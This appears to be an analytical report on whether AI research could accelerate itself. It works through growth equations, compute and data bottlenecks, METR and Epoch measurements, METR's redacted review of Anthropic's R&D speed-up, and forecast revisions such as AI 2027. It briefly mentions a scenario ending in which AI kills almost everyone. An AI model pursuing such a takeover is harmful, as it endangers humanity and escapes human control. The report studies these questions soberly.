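Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. The growth exponent p is also 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software is reducing the computing power needed for training.

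| Software quality | Months elapsed | Pace compared with the start | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 times | 3.4 months |
| 8 | 10.6 | 2.3 times | 2 months |
| 64 | 15.2 | 5 times | 27 days |
| 512 | 17.3 | 11 times | 12 days |
| 4,096 | 18.3 | 26 times | 5 days |
| infinity | 19.0 | – | – |

The doubling times add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) get the same date from the same assumptions in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. The pace is therefore ten times higher once nine-tenths of the time has passed, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This happens after about 17 months, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' figure of about a year and a half.

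The date is much less certain than the arithmetic because it depends heavily on r. With β unchanged, the singularity would come after 10 months if r were 1.9, after 34 months if it were 1.2, and after nearly 11 years if it were 1.05. As an illustration only, Li and colleagues turned the range of 0.73 to 2.09 into a probability distribution, which gave a 74% chance that r was above 1. If it was, the median wait was about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years.

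Knowing r exactly would not settle the date either. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.39 but moves the singularity from 19 months to 36. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they never hindered one another. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its two parts. If they are right, the evidence that research could accelerate itself is stronger than the evidence that it would reach ten times the pace in a year and a half.

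### Whether computing power would hold it back

The 19-month calculation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a workforce of millions would have to share the same chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research and development computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in research output when labour and chips expand together. If only labour expands, r must be cut to a third of its value. This lowers their estimates of r to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold.

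This is the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion, because it uses the same data as the argument for one. Chan and colleagues accept that growth in computing power probably biased the estimates of r upward, but their worked example doesn't correct for that bias.

An r below 1 would still allow a large temporary speed-up. If automation made the workforce about 140 times larger and r then fell to a third of 1.39, progress would at first be ten times faster than today and would return to today's pace after about 11 months. By then software would be nearly 70 times better, a gain that would otherwise have taken 27 months.

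Cutting r to a third assumes that extra thinking can always partly make up for missing experiments. If it can't, the speed-up has a fixed limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The limit depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. If the two start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 allows a speed-up of 2 times, 0.83 allows 32 times and 0.91 about 1,000 times. Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. A limit of 30 would rule out a singularity, but at that limit a decade of software progress would take four months, which is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

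Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025 and got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. When they compared only total amounts, labour and computing power replaced each other easily. When they assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, each was close to useless without the other. In that second case there would be no explosion, whatever the value of r. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the biggest runs in the same proportion, and companies would use the savings to train larger models. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and an automated workforce might get better at this.

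Putting new ideas to use may also require computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until computing power grows. Some evidence supports a milder version of this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but only small ones at small scale. However, researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed number of chips, because they could expect more chips the following year.

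Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Data and the tasks that resist automation

AI systems learned mostly from human-written text, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method also suits AI research, because an AI can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

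The loop could therefore accelerate progress in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. They think an acceleration limited to programming, mathematics and similar work is more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, economic growth could remain ordinary for some time, and AI could solve famous mathematical problems while still being mediocre at the everyday work expected of a colleague.

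Progress in AI research may stall on the tasks AI does badly, just as free labour in half of all tasks only doubles a firm's output. Cunningham and colleagues call the burst of progress before such a stall a growth spurt. While it lasted, it could look exactly like the start of an explosion. Spurts are most likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster. Some of this work also has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

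However, Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. The study shows what could happen under the right conditions, but no one has measured which research tasks will be the last to be automated or how much they would slow the rest. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, so debugging is not yet fully automated.

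### The time around the loop

In the growth equation, every improvement takes effect immediately, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of generations. Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and each generation of AI adds A² to it. Capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five generations, about 3.3 million. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability would be infinite by the end of the first generation. With separate generations, it grows faster than any exponential but stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

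Ord proves that a singularity requires the gains to add up to an unlimited total and the lengths of the generations to add up to a finite one. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years, and even a small fixed gain per generation is enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is infinite, and no gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity. The time needed to build the next system has to shrink toward zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. A shrinking doubling time for capability isn't sufficient. He regards growth that outruns any exponential without reaching a singularity as "the default" for a strong loop.

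Growth of this kind is possible even without delays. The equation dA/dt = A log A has the solution A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A community of A researchers might grow this way if its output depended on its size and each researcher's productivity rose slightly as the community grew, in proportion to log A. Ord found that Kurzweil had favoured this equation in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

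Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding a delay to the equation that Chan and colleagues use. Research labour at time t now depends on the quality of the software at an earlier time, t − D:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Over any period of length D, the workforce runs on software that existed when the period began, so its size and the progress it makes are both finite. Repeating the argument for each following period shows that A never becomes infinite, however large r is. The same result has been proved for a version in which ideas arrive at random moments.

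Growth is still fast without the infinity. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one in roughly that time. With a delay of three days, the same doubling would take less than a week.

The length of the delay therefore matters more than its existence, and it varies between improvements. A new model may need months of training, but a company can add a faster way of running an existing model, or better tools for it, within days. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. The theorem assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect instantly. In practice even the fastest improvements take a little time,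 and by Ord's result any minimum delay, however short, prevents a singularity.

A company could also slow the loop by moving some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues show that moving a fixed share only postpones the singularity in the version without delay. At λ = 1.40, moving half of them makes the wait about 2.6 times as long. Growth would slow to an ordinary exponential only if the share kept rising, to 47% when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable.

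Physical limits would eventually end any acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that r must at some point fall below 1. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them Google DeepMind researchers, expect this kind of growth to flatten into an S-curve long before any singularity, but they don't know at what level. A limit that applied only after a thousandfold improvement would make little difference to the first year and a half of the worked example.

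### Whether the threshold has been crossed

All of this concerns AI that does the whole of the research, whereas people still do part of it. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to partial automation. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution would keep progress speeding up even if the company added no staff or chips. Three numbers decide it, and their product must be above 1:

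- r, the returns to research effort
- the increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the number of points gained when software becomes about 2.7 times more efficient

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale. The third number is about 6.5. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

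They estimate the effect so far by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, engineers surveyed at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a tenfold gain. The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers do not speed up the experiments they are waiting for.

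Multiplying the last two numbers implies that, at 9% per point, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by about 0.56%, compared with the 1% assumed in Chan and colleagues' equation for full automation. The present loop would therefore sustain itself only if r were above about 1.8. Multiplying 0.56 by Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for language models and the other two fields gives 0.68 to 1.07, so the highest is just over the threshold of 1.

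The answer also depends on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would put r at about 2.1 and the product at 1.2. But that product still assumes the engineers' fourfold gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the product to about 0.6. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI research had not become self-sustaining over the period as a whole.

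An average over more than a year could hide a recent change. Suppose productivity had doubled over the first 12 of those ECI points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the latest gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since each new model now helps researchers far more than early language models did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

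Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold and add that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

AI progress could also accelerate through the loop that Altman described, in which AI's earnings pay for more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating inside AI companies. It could compensate for a software loop that is too weak to sustain itself, but it would be slower because companies have to build the chips and data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

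Better company records would narrow the range more than further refining the equations. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI that does research. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making companies report such figures to governments and outside auditors. Almost no information about spending on AI that does research is public, so outsiders can't tell how much of a laboratory's research effort already comes from its own models.

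## Measurements of whether AI progress has already sped up

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, access to many of its internal research records. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Public data had already shown AI progress speeding up from 2024, but AI could do little research then, so that earlier speedup must have had other causes.

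### METR's time horizons

METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then giving the model the same tasks and fitting a curve to its success rate. The curve falls as tasks take people longer, and the horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. In 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024.

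In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for Time Horizon 1.1. With these changes, the measured time horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* converts a doubling every seven months into growth of about 3.3-fold a year. A doubling every 89 days is 17-fold growth a year.

Growth in horizons does not seem to have kept accelerating after that. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's at 40 minutes in December 2024, a doubling about every six months. The horizon then doubled about every 3.3 months between o1 and GPT-5, which reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and about every 3.4 months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026. These few points fit an exponential followed by a steeper one, whereas on a hyperbola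 the doubling time would have kept falling.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace of AI progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and that share can rise quickly only while it is small. Such a shift could speed up progress without AI doing any research.

The longest horizons are also the least reliable. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of its range was more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of test data. If a model solves almost every task in the test, the task length at which it would fail half the time has to be estimated from a few very long tasks, or is longer than any of them.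 METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a lower bound, so it can't be used to tell whether progress sped up in 2026.

In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. Horizons are also much shorter when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. But the UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster trend doesn't depend on the 50% standard.

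### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of work. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Models eventually get nearly full marks on any one test. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model, so that it can compare an old model with a new one that took harder tests.

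On this index, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch put the recent rate at 14 points a year, so the pace increased once and has changed little since.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the increase more formally by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in 2024.

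Like Elo ratings in chess, ECI scores have no natural unit. A steady gain of 14 points a year could correspond to exponential growth in something else, such as the length of task a model can do, so the index can't be used to calculate the growth exponent p. It can show a change of pace if a point represents about the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down.

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of a second change. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Opus 4.6, on the AECI, its own version of the index. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line. Todd thought at the time that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

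### How much AI helps the people who build it

Benchmarks measure how fast models improve, but they don't show why. Several studies have tried to measure AI's contribution directly by estimating how much more its users get done.

A controlled trial would be the most convincing method, because it could compare similar work done with and without AI. METR (2026) explained in February why its own trial no longer worked. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It believed developers probably gained more from AI than they had a year earlier, but could not say how much.

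Surveys tend to err in the other direction. In the survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and made them three times as fast. The two figures can differ because people use AI for work that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. The workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

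In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled what each researcher achieved, under every standard economic model he tried. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as before, so his estimate may be too high if AI writes longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

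Anthropic's index of automation measures AI research more directly. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they might favour work done by other versions of Claude. The index also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the company's research and development goes as a result. If that 26% had needed no human time, and everyone who used to do it had moved to the rest, total output would have risen by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. People still had to supervise, so the gain from work that Claude led was probably smaller, though Claude's help with the other 74% would add to the total gain.

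### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined these kinds of evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 staff members and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the computing power used for training, and internal surveys. Its researchers also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

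The clearest result comes from the AECI, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and the rest of the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

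The unreleased models made a large difference. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its report on the model's tests and risks, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models, which helps to explain why Epoch's public index still looked steady. Epoch also tracks the best model from any company, whereas Anthropic may have been improving faster partly because it was catching up with rivals.

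METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to expand its training compute more quickly. It also considered informal Slack polls, in which staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered them quickly and because making a programmer 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

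METR attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration to AI. That share had risen over time, since other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI had so far contributed more by assisting human researchers than by working fully autonomously, though there were signs that this would change.

METR also described how its estimate could be wrong. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on the rest of a researcher's job. Progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it is. On the other hand, progress might become faster than the current pace if AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks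 had changed several times during the investigation.

### What the redactions leave uncheckable

The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material and describe some of it in general terms.

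Outsiders can most easily assess the finding that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, because they know its margin of error and what kind of index it comes from. The 80% figure is much harder to check, because they would need to know what else changed at Anthropic in the same period and how much each change contributed, which are the details the company wanted to hide from competitors. They also can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, or use METR's data to make their own estimate of r, the returns to research effort. Full access would not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them.

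Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This concern is reasonable if the speed-up is real. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

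METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May it had told Anthropic that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026). Having published that criticism, METR is unlikely to have accepted the company's figures uncritically in November.

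### How twice the pace becomes 1.7 times

METR's estimate of a doubling includes every cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's report led them to bring their forecasts forward.

The figure is easiest to understand if the causes multiply one another. A doubling can then split into two factors, with AI responsible for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale:

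2 = 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15

Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup. If the causes multiply, AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast. If they add, the figure for AI is 1.8. The choice of method matters much less than the estimates of the total speedup and AI's share of it. If the causes multiply and AI's share stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI. If AI were responsible for only half of a doubling, its figure would be 1.4.

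Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour accounts for about a third of the growth in research output and computing power for the rest. If so, staff would have to become about five times as productive (1.7³ is 4.9) to speed up progress 1.7 times, and the 12-fold gain from the Slack polls would speed it up 2.3 times. This makes the poll results less absurd than they first appear, but not necessarily reliable.

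An acceleration of 1.7 times would still not show that the loop can sustain itself, because that also depends on r. AI might speed up research by that much and no further, as a better microscope might in biology.

### Anthropic's finding of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six weeks before METR's report. In the system card, it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. thezvi notes that the card's estimate of the speed-up was 1.5 times or more.

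METR (2026) contributed a short evaluation to the same card. METR assessed whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5, and whether using the new model would do so. It had access to the model for ten working days and gave it five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The evaluation was much smaller than the investigation METR published in November.

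Several of these figures lie close to two, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Speed-up estimated in September |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest internal models |
| 1.9 | METR | Growth in benchmark scores, with those models |
| About 2 | METR | Overall pace on well-specified tasks, from all causes |
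| 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues | The part of that acceleration due to AI |

The September finding is consistent with METR's central estimate. Anthropic asked whether AI alone had doubled the pace, and METR's numbers imply that AI alone had raised it 1.7-fold. METR's data also include a model that finished training after the card came out. But the margin is narrow. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have doubled the pace once the overall pace reached 2.4 times the old one, which is within METR's range.

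METR and Anthropic disagreed more over an earlier statement. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall acceleration did exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

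METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy. METR's central figures support her view if the pace of progress only has to double, whatever the cause, but not if AI has to account for all of the doubling.

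### Evidence that AI still falls short as a researcher

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's published results on real research tasks had stayed flat. If newer models score higher on benchmarks but do no better on the company's own research problems, faster growth on an index like the AECI is weak evidence that they are better at research. This fits METR's warning that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. But Naam wrote about OpenAI, and METR investigated only Anthropic, so both could be right about the company they examined.

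Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Staff were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks. But the company's computing power had grown too, which would have allowed more experiments anyway, and people still had to direct the work. Running time is also a poor measure of research, because an agent that spends three days on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends three days making a discovery.

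In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research on their own. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed and rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

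Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. The trial is still useful because it separates engineering from the rest of research. Agents that can build and run an experiment can save a researcher a lot of time even if they can't yet produce an acceptable paper. The result is compatible with METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work mainly as an assistant, but it counts against the stronger claim that the models of mid-2026 could keep research going without people.

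### How soon anyone could detect an acceleration

Even with perfect records, an observer needs time to tell an acceleration from a run of luck. Li and colleagues calculated how long this takes in a simplified version of the feedback loop, where improvements to AI software arrive at random moments and each multiplies the software's quality by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays the same under steady growth but gets shorter each time in an explosion.

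Suppose every improvement makes the software 10% better. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, the first improvement takes an average of 19 days. Each average wait is then about 4% shorter than the one before, and the thirtieth is a little over 6 days. Thirty improvements take 11.4 months in the explosion. Under steady growth they would take about 18.6 months, though chance could easily add or subtract three months. The difference clearly exceeds the random variation only after about thirty improvements.

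For small improvements, the number an observer needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, and in this example it equals 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.037. The value of z depends on the error an observer will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real explosion, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 28.6, or 29 after rounding up. The exact calculation gives 30. The number is this low because the difference between the two cases grows with every improvement, so twice as many observations provide about eight times as much evidence.

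An observer would take 11.4 months on average to reach a decision. The model's singularity is expected at 17 months, so the warning would come five or six months before it. The warning comes earlier if progress consists of many small steps, and much later if it consists of a few large ones.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left |
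|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | about 9 days |

Li and colleagues designed the test to favour the observer, who knows the normal rate of progress and the strength of the acceleration in advance and sees every improvement as it happens. The acceleration also starts at the beginning of the record, whereas METR had to look for a change partway through. Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that an observer who does not know the normal rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% example, that means about 46 improvements and nearly 14 months, with three months left. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

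Real improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Similarly, a promising change to an AI training method can fail when engineers try it on a larger model.

The remaining time is still uncertain after an observer detects the explosion. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, and a precaution takes a year to prepare, then a 95% chance of being ready in time requires starting while the expected wait for a doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected wait starts at 4.5 months, so preparation begun on the first day would already be too late to meet that standard. Li and colleagues present these as results about a model, not as forecasts.

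Outsiders mostly see new models, each of which combines many improvements, so they are nearer the bottom of the table. A company that logs each gain in training efficiency is nearer the top and could recognise an acceleration months earlier. METR had access to records of this kind at Anthropic, but the public can't see them.

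## The dates forecasters now give, from 2027 to 2050

An acceleration can take most of a year to confirm, so forecasters have to set dates on incomplete evidence. In November 2026, some expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, while a large panel of experts had said in spring 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come around 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates are the easiest to examine because the group has explained each change.

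### How AI 2027 got its date

The group published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate programming in early 2027, AI then takes over their research, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The year came from the judgement of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Eli Lifland told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so he thought the event about as likely to come before then as after. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train it for those. The team made its numerical forecasts of the date late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.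 Lifland describes the forecasts as mostly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things moving that quickly.

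One of the supporting models projected METR's time horizons forward until AI could replace a company's programmers. With its middle estimates, the date was January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon came more easily than the last, and 20 months later, in September 2028, if growth was exponential.

### Four revisions in under a year

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
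|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of dating automated coding |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The rows give dates for different events. The dates from December to August are for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. The November dates are for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build. Kokotajlo's previous median for the researcher was the end of 2028, and Lifland's was about 2030.

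The December revision came mostly from changes to the model, not from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down a five-year delay in the model's date under Lifland's estimates. New estimates of the inputs added about a year, including seven months because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Lower projections of computing power and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing power needed for experiments. The remaining two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of progress, as if ideas never got harder to find. It also included a larger benefit from partial automation than the new model does. About half of that difference came from a bug,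 and the rest came from the choice of a more optimistic way to fill in the values between present-day AI and full automation of coding.

Lifland's own median moved by only about two years, because he had never fully trusted the old model. Kokotajlo mostly followed the new model, though he noticed that it clashed with his intuition that automated coding was less than five years away.

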